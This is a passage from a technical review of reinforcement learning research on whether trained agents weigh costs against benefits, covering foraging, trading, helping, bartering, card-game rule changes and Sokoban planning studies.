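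The results also do not show that the agents compared the current reward with an average. All four test distances lay within the range used in training, and a patch's colour revealed its current reward. An agent could have learned how dark a patch should be before leaving it at each distance, and interpolated for the distances in between. A stronger test would use distances well beyond 12 metres, or make the agents walk more slowly after training.

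### Recordings from the memory units

Wispinski and colleagues looked inside the networks for a signal like one neuroscientists had found in macaques. The neuroscientists had recorded neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, while the monkeys played a computerised foraging game. According to *Foraging optimally in social neuroscience*, the neurons fired faster and faster during a visit until the monkey left the patch, and firing rose most steeply on visits that ended early. When travel took longer, firing rose more slowly and reached a higher level before the monkey left. This resembles evidence accumulation, a proposed mechanism in which a signal builds until it reaches a threshold and triggers a decision.

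Wispinski and colleagues analysed 3,790 patch visits by one agent in detail and report consistent results in several others. They sorted the visits at each distance into four groups, from the earliest departures to the latest. In one memory unit, activity rose faster on visits that would end early, and the difference lasted for 19 consecutive steps. The patch faded in the same way on every visit, so the unit was not merely tracking its colour. The correlation was weak (−0.12 at the step reported in detail). A pattern of activity across many units, which accounted for 14% of the variation in the memory layer, showed the same effect.

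When the patches were farther apart, the agent's signal only partly matched the monkeys'. It covered a larger range between entering and leaving a patch, much like the higher threshold in monkeys. The monkeys' signal also rose more slowly, but the agent's showed no detectable slowing.

The larger range may have a simpler explanation. The agent stayed longer when the patches were farther apart, so the patch was darker when it left. A unit that tracked darkness would have covered a larger range even if no threshold had moved.

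Wispinski and colleagues recorded the activity but did not alter it, so they could not tell whether the rising signal made the agent leave. Other researchers later made this kind of change to the plans of agents playing Sokoban. Wispinski and colleagues also caution that neither their agents nor animals necessarily accumulate evidence. To show that the agent makes an internal comparison, researchers would also have to find a representation of the average reward or the travel cost.

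### Does good foraging require a world model?

In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) argue that efficient foraging comes from the ability to anticipate, not from maximising reward alone. They built a two-dimensional version of the task and trained three agents on it. One was DreamerV2, the model-based system that had failed to adapt quickly to changed rewards in earlier tests. The other two were model-free. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) improves a policy in small steps using fresh experience, while R2D2 learns the values of actions from stored experience.

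The patches were 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart. The paper's formula gives best stays of 24, 30, 35 and 40 steps, respectively. DreamerV2 came close to the theorem's predictions at all four distances, although it tended to stay slightly too long. PPO was far off at every distance. On average, it stayed longest on the map where it should have stayed the shortest time, and it wandered between patches. R2D2 showed no sign of learning, so Fonseca and colleagues left it out of the tests.

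Fonseca and colleagues then examined what DreamerV2 had learned by making its world model predict 50 steps ahead and turning the predictions into pictures. The pictures reproduced the layout of the patches and their gradual darkening. The researchers also plotted 20,000 of the model's internal states. States with different patch colours and layouts formed separate groups, and the states with the highest estimated value were those with plenty of reward left in the patch.

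Fonseca and colleagues interpret these predictions as a form of planning. However, DreamerV2 normally uses imagined sequences to train its policy, which then chooses actions directly. The researchers modified the system to produce the pictures during testing. The pictures are good evidence that the world model could predict depletion, but they do not show that the agent used such predictions when deciding to leave a patch.

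The comparison with PPO only weakly supports the broader claim about world models. Each agent had 1.5 million steps of training, an eightieth of what Wispinski and colleagues gave their model-free agents, and Fonseca and colleagues did not tune any method's settings. The two tasks also differed in their controls and observations, so it is hard to say how much training PPO would have needed. But model-free agents had already come close to the discounted optimum, on average, in a world that required more complicated movement. The new result is therefore better evidence that DreamerV2 learns quickly than that model-free agents cannot learn the task.

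The size of the rewards may also have mattered. Fonseca and colleagues took their reward settings from the earlier study, but report a starting reward of 30 instead of 1/30, which makes every reward 900 times as large. This does not change the best length of stay, but it can disrupt training. DreamerV2's listed settings include a transformation that turns every reward above about 3 into almost exactly 1. If rewards starting at 30 had been transformed this way, a patch would have seemed as good to the agent after 200 steps as at the start, and the agent would have had little reason to leave after 24 to 40 steps. It is therefore unclear what rewards each method learned from.

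The test maps were also the four maps used in training. Even DreamerV2's success could come from four memorised stays, one for each map.

PPO can learn complicated foraging behaviour with more training. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents with memory in ForageWorld, a 96 × 96 grid where agents had to eat, drink, sleep and escape predators. The agents could see only a small area around them. After exploring, they returned directly to places where they had found food. They preferred places where they had seen more cows, their food, and avoided places where they had met more predators.

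Early in training, the ForageWorld agents mostly stood still near their starting point. Their behaviour changed abruptly after about 20,000 rounds of updates, so if training had stopped early, PPO would have seemed unable to forage. Fonseca and colleagues' PPO agent trained for about 375 rounds, according to its listed settings, though a round may not involve the same amount of experience in both studies.

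Nobody has calculated the optimal behaviour in ForageWorld, so we can't say how close the agents' trade-offs came to it. The main agents also had some help with prediction, because they were trained to estimate their own position as well as to maximise reward. Agents without this training did worse in large arenas, and the researchers could no longer read their position from the memory units. Learning to predict position evidently helped, even without a full world model.

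In principle, the basic foraging task does not require a world model, because the theorem uses only the current and average reward rates. Zeraati, Oña Jodar and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Foraging by Learning the World Model*, point out that this depends on patches refilling immediately. They calculated the best policy for a forager that visits three gradually refilling patches in a fixed order. When refilling was much slower than travel, the best policy earned more than the theorem's rule or any other single threshold, because its leaving point depended on the state of all three patches.

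Zeraati and colleagues conclude that a forager needs a complete model of such an environment. Their calculation shows that the forager needs to respond to the state of every patch. A model-free agent with a memory might also learn to do this. They compared the best policy with simpler fixed rules and did not train model-free agents.

A model may still make learning more efficient. Kilpatrick and El Hady found that a forager that estimates how its environment works earns significantly more than one that learns when to leave from reward alone, as long as its assumptions about depletion are roughly correct. This fits DreamerV2's advantage after limited training, but it also suggests that a world model with bad assumptions would do worse.

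### A trading game with an exact solution

PPO's failure in Fonseca and colleagues' task could be due to too little training or poor settings. Another study from 2026 looks more closely at how PPO can fail when the reward is correct. It uses a game from *Nash Equilibrium between Brokers and Traders* (Cartea, Jaimungal and Sánchez-Betancourt, 2024), in which a broker trades with two kinds of client and ends up holding or owing shares. One kind has private information about where the price is heading, while the other buys and sells at random. The broker can reduce its holdings by trading on a public exchange.

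The cost of trading grows with the square of the speed, but trading slowly leaves the broker exposed to price changes. Cartea and colleagues worked out the exact best strategies for the broker and the informed client. The broker's best trading speed at each moment is a weighted sum of five quantities, including its own holdings and the random client's orders, with weights that change over time.

Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, replaced the broker with a PPO agent. They derived a reward for each step from the broker's overall payoff and checked mathematically that the rewards add up to the right total on average. They also confirmed that dividing the game into 5,000 steps introduced negligible error. An agent that maximised the total reward would therefore trade almost exactly as the solution prescribes.

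Five agents of each type trained for four million steps, using either a simple network or one with a memory. Without the random client, the simple network came fairly close to the solution. Its typical error in trading speed was 5.5 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 16.3 for the network with a memory. The results were much worse with the client's random orders.

| What the broker could observe | Method | Average payoff | Typical error in speed |
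|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Exact solution | 0.13 | 0 |
| Everything | PPO, simple network | −7.06 | 20.4 |
| Everything | PPO, network with memory | −39.19 | 31.3 |
| Only part of the situation | Exact formula with estimates | 0.13 | 0.7 |
| Only part of the situation | PPO, simple network | −21.68 | 24.8 |
| Only part of the situation | PPO, network with memory | −24.11 | 26.6 |

In the second set of tests, Wong and Campajola hid the informed client's holdings and private information. A program that estimated both from past trades and put the estimates into the exact formula still got almost as high a payoff as with full information. The broker's history therefore contained enough information for a good policy, but PPO did not learn to use it.

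### Why the broker failed

The networks seemed complex enough for the task. When Wong and Campajola trained the simple network to copy the exact solution, its typical error was about 2, even when it controlled the game on its own. They ran this check without random orders, so it does not directly cover the case in which PPO failed. But random orders add only one more term to the weighted sum, which such a network should be able to handle.

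The problem was more likely in the critic, a second network that PPO trains to estimate the value of each situation. PPO uses these estimates to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. In each of 120 situations, Wong and Campajola simulated the results of two trading speeds, one 10 units above the agent's choice and one 10 units below. The critic's estimates favoured the better speed 51.7% of the time, which is about chance.

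The same critics could distinguish situations with high expected rewards from those with low ones. But a policy improves by comparing actions within a situation, and the differences in value between actions are tiny. Trading at a speed of 30 instead of 10 for one step raises the trading cost by only about 0.0002, while the agents' total losses were often several units. Idealised policy iteration avoids this problem because it calculates the value of every action exactly.

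Exploration may also have contributed. Without random orders, the agents that came close to the solution began training with random variation of about 20 units in their trading speeds, compared with about 1 for the simple networks that faced random orders. The two cases therefore differed in more than the client's behaviour. Wider exploration might have helped with random orders too, although Wong and Campajola found that it made results worse when training started from the exact solution.

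### Attempts to repair it

No change to the reward reliably fixed the agent. Removing a small correction term made no consistent difference. Multiplying every reward by 100 lowered the payoff in all five runs, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged. This makes it more plausible that the large rewards in Fonseca and colleagues' foraging task caused problems for PPO.

Wong and Campajola also tried reward shaping, which gives an agent extra guidance without changing which policy is best. They used the exact solution to calculate the value of every situation and added the change in that value to the reward at each step. With $v$ as the agent's trading speed and $v^*$ as the exact solution's speed before any limits on trading, the average reward for an action became

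$$-c\,(v - v^*)^2$$

where $c$ is positive. On average, each step now directly penalised the agent for departing from the best action. It no longer had to work out the delayed consequences of its trades. But the rewards also became about 75% more variable from step to step, and the payoff improved in only three of five paired runs. The average improvement was 1.57, with a confidence interval from −5.00 to 8.14.

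The most reliable improvement came from starting with the exact solution. Wong and Campajola kept that solution fixed, halved the trading cost and trained PPO to add a correction to its actions. At the new cost, the old solution earned 0.296, while a recalculated one earned 0.530. PPO's correction raised the old solution's payoff to 0.302. All five runs improved, but on average they closed only 2.22% of the gap. When they raised the cost by half instead, PPO made no clear improvement. In both cases, recalculating the formula with the new cost gave the best strategy without further training.

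## Experiments that raise or lower a cost

The broker in the trading game hardly adjusted to a new trading cost, even with further training. A single change in cost gives only one comparison, whereas psychologists who study animal motivation raise a cost in steps and record when the animal gives up. In a progressive-ratio test, as Mao and colleagues describe it, an animal might have to respond twice for the first reward, then 4, 8, 16 and 32 times for later ones. The point at which it stops, called the break point, measures how much effort the reward is worth to it. In a related test, the animal chooses between a small reward within easy reach and a large one behind a barrier, and the experimenter raises the barrier until the animal switches to the small reward.

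A cost curve plots behaviour against cost while the benefit stays fixed. For the warehouse robot, it would show the longest trip worth making at each step cost. A single comparing robot would produce the whole curve, but an experimenter could get the same curve from several memorising robots, each trained at a different cost. A curve drawn from separately trained agents therefore shows that training responds to costs, but doesn't show that any one agent weighs them.

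### Helping across a desert

Mao and colleagues drew cost curves for helping. In their simulated world, a tall agent and a short agent eat fruit. The tall agent can pick and digest all of it. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit, cannot reach into trees, and fails in 70% of its attempts to pick fruit from a shrub. The tall agent cannot tell the colours apart, so it has to notice which fruit the short agent is trying to get. The researchers counted it as helping when the tall agent picked a yellow fruit that the short agent had failed to get and dropped it for the short agent to eat. Helping was costly because it involved crossing a desert, where the tall agent could not eat.

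Whenever the tall agent's recent fruit intake exceeded its partner's, training penalised it by $\beta$ times the difference. The researchers trained one tall agent at each of three values of $\beta$ (0.75, 0.5 and 0.25), then froze the agents and tested them on deserts of different widths. The agents helped less as the desert widened. The agent with the highest $\beta$ consistently helped more than the middle one, and the agent with the lowest did not help at all once the cost rose.

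Each curve comes from a single frozen agent, so it is evidence that the agent itself was sensitive to cost, not just the training process. The agents could at least partly observe the cost, since they saw nine squares ahead and had a memory. But they had trained on many widths, so they might only have been following a learned curve.

The three agents also had different incentives. In the paper's formula, recent intake fades by 2.5% per step, so giving the short agent one fruit narrows the gap by 1 at first and by 0.975 a step later, for a total of 40 summed over all later steps. If a fruit is worth 1 point, handing one over saves the tall agent up to $40\beta$ points in later penalties, which is 30, 20 and 10 points for the three agents. Discounting would reduce these figures, and the penalty disappears when the short agent catches up. Even 10 points would seem to justify crossing a narrow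 desert, so the third agent may have failed to learn how to help, rather than judged that helping wasn't worthwhile.

Mao and colleagues proposed two criteria for judging whether an agent does the right thing for the right reason. The more moral agent should be less sensitive to cost when the behaviour matters morally, and it should still respond sensibly to cost when the behaviour is morally neutral. The agents with higher $\beta$ met the first criterion, but the researchers did not test the second, so the most helpful agent may simply have been inflexible. They suspected that if they removed the short agent, the tall agents would not understand the difference and would carry on as before.

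### Charging for each decision

In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025) subtracted a charge $c$ from an agent's reward for every decision it made in Atari games. A standard agent makes 12 decisions a second. Theirs could hold an action for up to eight times as long, and so decide as rarely as 1.5 times a second. The researchers set $c$ for each game by dividing a fully trained standard agent's score by the number of decisions it had made. If the standard agent scored 20 points in 10,000 decisions, $c$ would be 0.002 and the charges would cancel its entire score.

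Across 46 games, the charged agents averaged 3.6 decisions a second. They outscored standard agents in 75% of the games after the same number of training decisions, but holding actions for longer also let them play more of each game.

Orenstein and colleagues trained ten agents per game in Pong, Breakout and Asterix at each of five penalties for making a decision, from $c/10$ to $10c$. The agents made decisions less often as the penalty rose. In Breakout and Asterix, they accepted lower scores to make fewer decisions when the penalty was high, while in Pong they kept a high score even at very low decision rates.

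Because these curves come from separately trained agents, they show what training does at each charge. The agents could not observe the charge, which affected only their rewards. They compared actions by choosing the one with the highest estimated value, but each estimate already combined points with charges. Suppose that making eight decisions instead of one would earn an extra $5c$ in points. At a charge of $c$, the seven additional decisions would add $7c$ in charges, so holding the action is better. If the charge then fell to $c/10$, those decisions would add only $0.7c$ and be well worth making. An agent whose training had stopped before the change would still hold the action, because its estimates include the old charge.

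Within a game, an agent did make decisions more often when they were more useful. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out blocks, the trained agent decided more often late in the game, when the ball was faster and the paddle smaller, and less often while the ball was stuck behind the blocks. It could have done this by learning how often to decide in each kind of scene.

### A penalty that helped trade to emerge

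A cost can also change what agents discover during training. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Johanson, Hughes and colleagues built a simulated fruit market. Apple farmers harvest apples reliably but succeed with bananas only 5% of the time, and they get more reward from eating bananas. Banana farmers have the opposite skills and preferences, so both can gain from trade. An agent that goes 30 steps without eating then loses 1 point per step.

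With this hunger penalty, the agents quickly learned to trade. Agents trained without it hardly traded and earned much less combined reward. Yet the penalty is easy to avoid, and agents trained with it soon incurred almost none of it.

Johanson and colleagues considered two explanations. Without hunger, agents might eat every fruit at once and have nothing left to offer. Or they might look only for the fruit they preferred to eat, and never hold the kind that others wanted. To separate these explanations, the researchers added a control condition with no hunger penalty, in which apple farmers could harvest only apples and banana farmers only bananas. Every farmer then produced something to trade, but had no reason to save any. Trade still emerged, so immediate eating could not be the whole explanation. But it emerged later than with hunger, after a period in which the agents carried almost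 no fruit, so both behaviours seem to have contributed.

An agent that knew the rules and could plan would have traded with or without the penalty. The penalty mattered because it led agents to carry spare fruit, which gave them something to offer when they tried actions at random.

The researchers also varied the cost of movement. When movement was free, the farmers produced almost the same amount whatever the price of their fruit. At a cost of 0.25 points per step, production responded slightly more to price. At a cost of 1, trade largely disappeared, but agents facing the same cost did learn to trade when the researchers added a marketplace that always made the same offer in the same place. Johanson and colleagues think the other agents struggled because their trading partners were still learning too, so the loss of trade may not show that the agents had weighed its costs against its benefits.

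Scarcity changed behaviour more clearly. In one version of the market, eight farmers worked in a middle region between one rich in apples and one rich in bananas. They sold only what they grew as long as the middle region had at least half its normal number of trees. When the researchers cut the trees to a quarter, about half of the farmers also began buying fruit where it was cheap and reselling it where it was expensive. When only a tenth of the trees remained, six of the eight did. With a quarter of the trees, the resellers earned 22% more than the other apple farmers and 32% more than the other banana farmers. The rest had the same costs and opportunities but never found this better trade-off.

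### Agents that could not quit

An agent can reach a break point only if it can give up. Many standard training set-ups don't allow this, so the agent has to continue each attempt, or episode, until it ends. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *The Courage to Stop*, compare this to the sunk cost fallacy, people's tendency to persist with a bad investment because of how much they have already put into it. In mazes with long dead ends, their standard agents spent much of their training in unproductive places.

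Liu and colleagues added a rule that usually ends an episode early if the agent's estimate of future reward is below the median estimate at the same step of recent episodes. The rule is less likely to end an episode in unfamiliar situations, where the agent may still have something to learn. With this rule, the agents learned faster in the mazes and in several simulated robot tasks. But the researchers wrote the rule, so the agents did not learn from reward when to quit. The study also did not vary any cost.

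The comparison with sunk costs is loose because these agents, unlike people who commit the fallacy, could not quit. A closer test would give the agent a way to quit and would vary how much it had already put in, while keeping its prospects the same. The agent would also need a reason to quit, because the benefit of quitting in this study was more useful training data, which does not count as reward within the episode.

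*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) describes agents whose tasks never end but who can reset the environment, at a cost, when they get stuck. These agents often earned about as much reward as agents with preset resets, and sometimes more. The comparison left out the cost of resetting, so it doesn't show whether the agents timed their resets well given that cost.

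Of the four main studies, only Mao and colleagues' tested the same agent at several costs.

| Study | Cost | Same agent at several costs? | Could the agent observe the cost? | Did the cost change after training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | Width of the desert | Yes | Partly | Yes, but it had also varied during training |
| Orenstein and colleagues | Charge per decision | No | Only through reward | No |
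| Johanson and colleagues | Hunger and movement penalties | No | Only through reward | No |
| Liu and colleagues | None varied | – | – | – |

### When a game's rules change

Video-game updates let researchers study what happens when costs change after training. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, trained model-free agents to play *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game in which the player builds a deck while fighting through three acts. The agents won 73% of games on average at the highest difficulty with the five original characters. They received a reward of 1 for winning and small bonuses for progress, though the bonuses turned out to be unnecessary.

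The agents learned to trade one resource for another at rates that no designer had set. To find the price of a potion in health points, Wang and colleagues measured how the agent's estimate of its prospects, $V$, changed over each fight and fitted

$$\Delta V = b_h\,\Delta\text{health} + b_p\,\Delta\text{potions}$$

The ratio $b_p/b_h$ gives a potion's value in health points. If a potion improved the agent's prospects by 0.03 and a health point improved them by 0.002, the potion would be worth 15 health points. In the third act, with fewer but tougher fights left, a potion was worth over one and a half times as much health as in the first. The healthier the agents were, the more often they accepted when the game offered a reward in exchange for health. So a single agent responded to costs it could observe, although it had met similar situations many times in training.

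Rule changes were harder for the agent to handle. A card called Forgotten Ritual originally gave the player energy, which is needed to play other cards. An update made it work only if the player had removed another card from the fight in the same turn. One character's win rate fell by 10 percentage points, entirely because of this change. The agent recovered within three to five hours of further training by giving up the card, which it had previously taken three times out of four.

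Wang and colleagues then restored the original rule. Without further training, the agent was offered the card 156 times and never took it. When training resumed, it ignored the card for about 200 million decisions and needed 400 to 500 million to return to half its old rate of taking it. After the earlier rule change, that rate had halved in only about 35 million decisions. The agent learned only from options it tried, so once it had stopped taking the card, it had little chance to discover that the card was good again. Its slow recovery was therefore due more to not detecting the change than to failing to weigh it.

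A later update changed 40 cards for another character, and the agent's win rate with that character fell from 55% to 21%. After 300 million more decisions, the agent had regained only 10 of the 34 percentage points. It still almost never took eight of the 12 cards that the update had made stronger.

The agents also neglected cards that are useful only in combination, where the cost is immediate but the benefit depends on a later choice. Wang and colleagues forced an agent to take a family of related cards in half of its training games. In the other half, the agent began to choose them without being forced, starting with the card that works alone and then adding the ones that depend on it. It could evidently learn the trade-off, but ordinary trial and error rarely gave it the necessary experience.

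### Design changes that speed up relearning

Some agents recover faster because of how researchers design them. In tests by Wan and colleagues, PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted poorly to a local change in reward, partly because their old experience contradicted the new, according to *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023). Both systems adapted once researchers removed outdated records of the affected area from their stored experience.

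In *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026), agents choose between learned routines and are penalized for switching. By design, the penalty depends on the value the agent would lose by abandoning its current routine, so it shrinks when that routine stops working. After the goal moved in a simulated pinball maze, these agents reached it in 52% of the next ten episodes, compared with 18% for agents with a fixed penalty. Results varied widely between runs, and all the agents eventually recovered.

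In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) say that current methods for learning under safety limits are hard to adapt when costs change. Their system instead stores what is likely to happen separately from what it will cost, so a new cost requires retraining one table of numbers rather than the whole network. The agents penalized for each Atari decision had no such separation. In all three cases, though, the designers supplied the part that made adaptation quicker.

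### When a game gets easier

If an agent weighs costs against benefits, removing a cost should not make it perform worse. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, using trained Atari agents without retraining them. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and loses time when a car hits it. The researchers stopped the cars in two ways. The table gives typical scores for agents trained by six methods.

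| Training method | Original game | Cars stopped at the edge | Cars stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 27 | 6 | 0 |
| C51 | 32 | 34 | 0 |
| PPO | 31 | 39 | 8 |
| IMPALA | 33 | 11 | 35 |
| i-DQN | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| MDQN | 34 | 40 | 0 |

Several agents exploited either the empty road or the motionless traffic but failed completely on the other. People handled such changes much more easily. In a study with more than 120 participants, their scores improved on 13 of 15 modified games.

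These failures may come from the screen looking unfamiliar rather than from the agents weighing costs and benefits badly. When Blüml and colleagues changed the colour of the player's character in Boxing, typical scores fell from between 77 and 99 to below zero, although no cost had changed. In Kangaroo, removing the enemies reduced scores from thousands of points to almost nothing. But the agents had been earning points by punching those enemies, so the change removed a benefit as well as a danger. A better test would change the penalty for being hit and show the agent the new penalty in a form it had already learned to read.

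### Costs that the agent can see

Some researchers train agents to read a cost or a limit as part of their input. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Moeini, Kwon and colleagues trained agents on many tasks and then froze their parameters. In a new task, the agent sees its past rewards and costs, along with how much cost it may still incur. It acts more boldly when the researchers raise this budget and more cautiously when they lower it. Training penalised the agent for exceeding the budget and used separate networks to estimate future rewards and future costs.

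However, a budget limits how much an agent can use but does not penalize use within that limit. An agent with a budget of 10 can use all 10 on a tiny gain and lose nothing, unless it could have used the budget better later. Keeping within a budget is therefore weaker evidence that an agent weighs costs against benefits than refusing a gain that is not worth its cost.

Agents that learn from recorded data often can't adjust even to a new limit. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most methods for training them safely use one fixed limit and generalise poorly to others. CDT, an earlier method that takes the limit as an input, did only partly better in tests described in *GAS* (2026). It exceeded tight limits and was too cautious under loose ones. It responded too weakly to the change, like the foragers that adjusted too little to distance. The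 paper's new method stayed within the limits across the whole range while still earning high rewards.

Other agents receive weights that specify how much each goal matters, and therefore how much of one to trade for another. *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026) describes a small example in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart and incurs a penalty for switching actions. As the researchers increased the weight on smoothness, the same model, without retraining, gradually switched actions less often and balanced the pole for less time.

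An agent can score well on standard tests of this ability while ignoring the weights, as de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, point out. One common measure is expected utility,

$$\mathrm{EU} = \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[\max_{v\in F}\; v\cdot w\right]$$

where $w$ is a set of weights and $F$ contains the best results the agent achieved under any weights. For each $w$, the measure picks out the most suitable result in $F$, even if the agent did something else when given that $w$.

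Suppose a delivery robot can drive fast, scoring 10 for speed and 0 for saving energy, or economically, scoring 0 and 10. If it drives economically when told that only speed matters, and fast when told that only energy matters, it scores 0 on the goal that matters both times. Expected utility still gives it the maximum score of 10 for both settings, because $F$ contains the right result for each. De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose instead using a rank correlation to check whether the results for each goal rise with its weight. This robot would score −1, and one that ignored its weights would score about 0.

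## What is found inside a trained network: the Sokoban studies

An agent that compares costs with benefits and one that follows a learned curve can make the same choices, so behavioural experiments may not distinguish them. Researchers have looked for the difference inside networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse.

### The puzzle and the network

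In the usual research version of Sokoban, four boxes and four targets lie among walls in an 8 × 8 area. The agent pushes a box by walking into it and cannot pull, so one wrong push can make the level impossible to finish. The agent receives a reward of −0.1 for each step, +1 for each box it pushes onto a target, −1 for each box it pushes off a target, and +10 for finishing the level.

These rewards create fewer trade-offs than they seem to. Until the level ends, the agent loses 0.1 per step whatever it does, so pushing a box for 15 steps incurs the same penalty as wandering about for 15 steps. The penalty matters only because the agent can reduce the total by finishing sooner. The agent therefore has only two things to weigh, the length of each possible solution and any time it spends before starting on one.

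Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the network that most of this research uses. They trained it with a model-free method and gave it no component designed for planning. Its memory is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square, and the network applies the same small calculation at every square. The best version has three layers and runs through them three times at each step of the game. Because the memory carries over, the network can continue a calculation from one step to the next.

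After a billion training steps, this network solved 99% of ordinary test levels. A large network without a memory solved 96%, and an agent built to simulate moves solved 84%. Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour: an agent plans if it copes with new situations, learns from limited data and does better with more time to think. Their network met all three criteria, but these do not specify what the network computes.

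### Reading a plan and rewriting it

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network for two billion steps and used probes to look for a plan. For each square, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box from there, if it ever did. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The probe correctly predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead.

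A probe might predict the next push from activity that records the positions of the boxes and walls, even if the network chooses its pushes in some other way. The researchers therefore also rewrote the plan to see whether the agent would follow the new one.

A probe of this kind multiplies the network's activity $h$ by a list of weights $p$ to get a score for, say, "push up from this square". To rewrite the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues made the smallest change to the activity that would raise the score to a chosen level $\alpha$:

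$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)$$

They then checked whether the agent did what the new plan specified. The table shows how well each of four probes predicted the future and how often changing the activity had the intended effect. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100%, falls when a probe misses events or predicts ones that never happen.

| What the probe predicted | F1 score | Success of changes, on average | Success when any of several changes counted |
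|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box push | 86% | 49% | 83% |
| Direction of the agent's own movement | 72% | 7% | 21% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74% | 6% | 15% |
| Which target the agent will fill next | 54% | 5% | 13% |

Three of the probes could read a fair amount about the future, but changing what they read had little effect on behaviour. Only changing the plan for the boxes had a strong effect. The average for the box plan is lower partly because the agent tended to ignore changes that would have made it push a box into an obvious dead end. The last column therefore counts a success if the agent accepted any of the alternatives.

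*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* tested a separately trained copy of the network on 400 handmade levels, each with a short route and a longer one. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers altered its memory to mark the short route as unused and to point the first move towards the longer one. When the routes were for the agent, it then took the longer one in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer they altered. When the routes were for a box, the agent pushed it along the longer one in 56% to 81% of levels. Random changes of similar size to the memory succeeded in only 4% to 34% of levels.

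The agent therefore stores a plan and acts on it. But the researchers ruled out the short route without raising its apparent cost, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent had chosen that route because it cost less. To test this, they would need to find a signal in the network that represents a route's cost, increase it, and see whether the agent switched routes.

### Walking in circles to gain time

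The agent in Taufeeque and colleagues' study sometimes walked in a circle, returning to where it started without touching a box. The shortest circle, one step away and one step back, lowers the agent's total reward by 0.2 and leaves the board unchanged, but it gives the network two more steps to work on its plan.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the plan improves. If $v$ is the value of starting immediately and $v'$ is the value of starting with the improved plan, a two-step circle pays when

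$$-0.1 - 0.1\gamma + \gamma^2 v' > v$$

This is the condition for useful thinking from Hanna and Corrado's theorem, with a step penalty added. Taufeeque and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.97. If starting immediately is worth 3, the improved plan must be worth at least 3.4. About half of the difference covers the step penalties, and the rest covers the delay to later rewards.

Holding the agent still for the first six steps, while its network kept running, raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%. In the levels it solved only with this extra time, the agent otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

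Taufeeque and colleagues argue that training taught the agent to circle in order to gain this time. They recorded 13,702 circles on medium-difficulty levels, and most began in the first five steps, when a mistake can do the most damage. The agent also tended to circle when its plan was poor. On hard levels, the plan's F1 score averaged 51% when a circle began, compared with 68% at the same point in episodes where the agent was not circling.

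Plans also improved faster during circles. The F1 score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 at other times, and the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step instead of 1.37. However, the researchers matched the two groups only by how far the episode had progressed. A plan that starts at 51% has more room to improve than one that starts at 68%, so part of the difference might have appeared without any circling.

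Experiments that directly gave the agent extra time are more convincing evidence that most circles were a way of waiting. Making the agent think for six steps at the start removed about 75% of early circles. In another test, the researchers waited until the agent was about to circle and held it still for as many steps as the circle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then spent 30 steps or more following the same path it had originally taken after circling.

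### What happened when waiting became cheaper

The original agent had no way to stand still. Taufeeque and colleagues trained new agents that could, with a penalty of 0.1 for a move and 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1 for standing still. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more the agents did it instead of circling. The total time they spent circling or standing still stayed about the same or fell slightly.

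The researchers expected the total to stay constant because every step still carried a penalty. But an agent that weighed the cost of waiting against its benefit should wait somewhat longer when the penalty falls. In the example above, halving the penalty reduces the improvement needed to justify a two-step wait from about 0.4 to 0.3. The required improvement does not fall by half because the loss from delay is unchanged. The agents switched to the way of waiting with the smaller penalty but did not wait more.

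Over the same range of penalties, the share of levels solved fell from 70% to 60%. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the performance as similar, but the fall is larger than the gain from six forced thinking steps. The agents differed in skill as well as in how they waited, so their total waiting times are harder to compare. They were also trained separately, as in the Atari experiments that penalized each decision, so the results don't show that any one agent took the penalty into account.

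The circling could result from a simple rule of moving around near the start until the plan is complete enough. If waiting raised rewards on average, training would strengthen such a rule, and the network would never need to calculate the value of a particular wait. A probe for whether the agent was currently circling did poorly, with an F1 score of 31% compared with 13% for always giving the same answer. The researchers concluded that the network probably does not represent that it is circling. This is consistent with such a rule, although the network could still estimate the benefit of waiting in a form nobody has found.

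### The dispute over evaluation

The two research groups agreed that the network forms a plan and follows it, but disagreed about how it forms the plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* counts an agent as planning only if it also evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences, and concludes that this agent does. The evidence for evaluation is that the agent's plans changed. In one level, the probe first showed a plan to push a box along a direct but blocked route, and then a plan to use a longer route that worked. In another, the agent changed which target it planned to push a box to.

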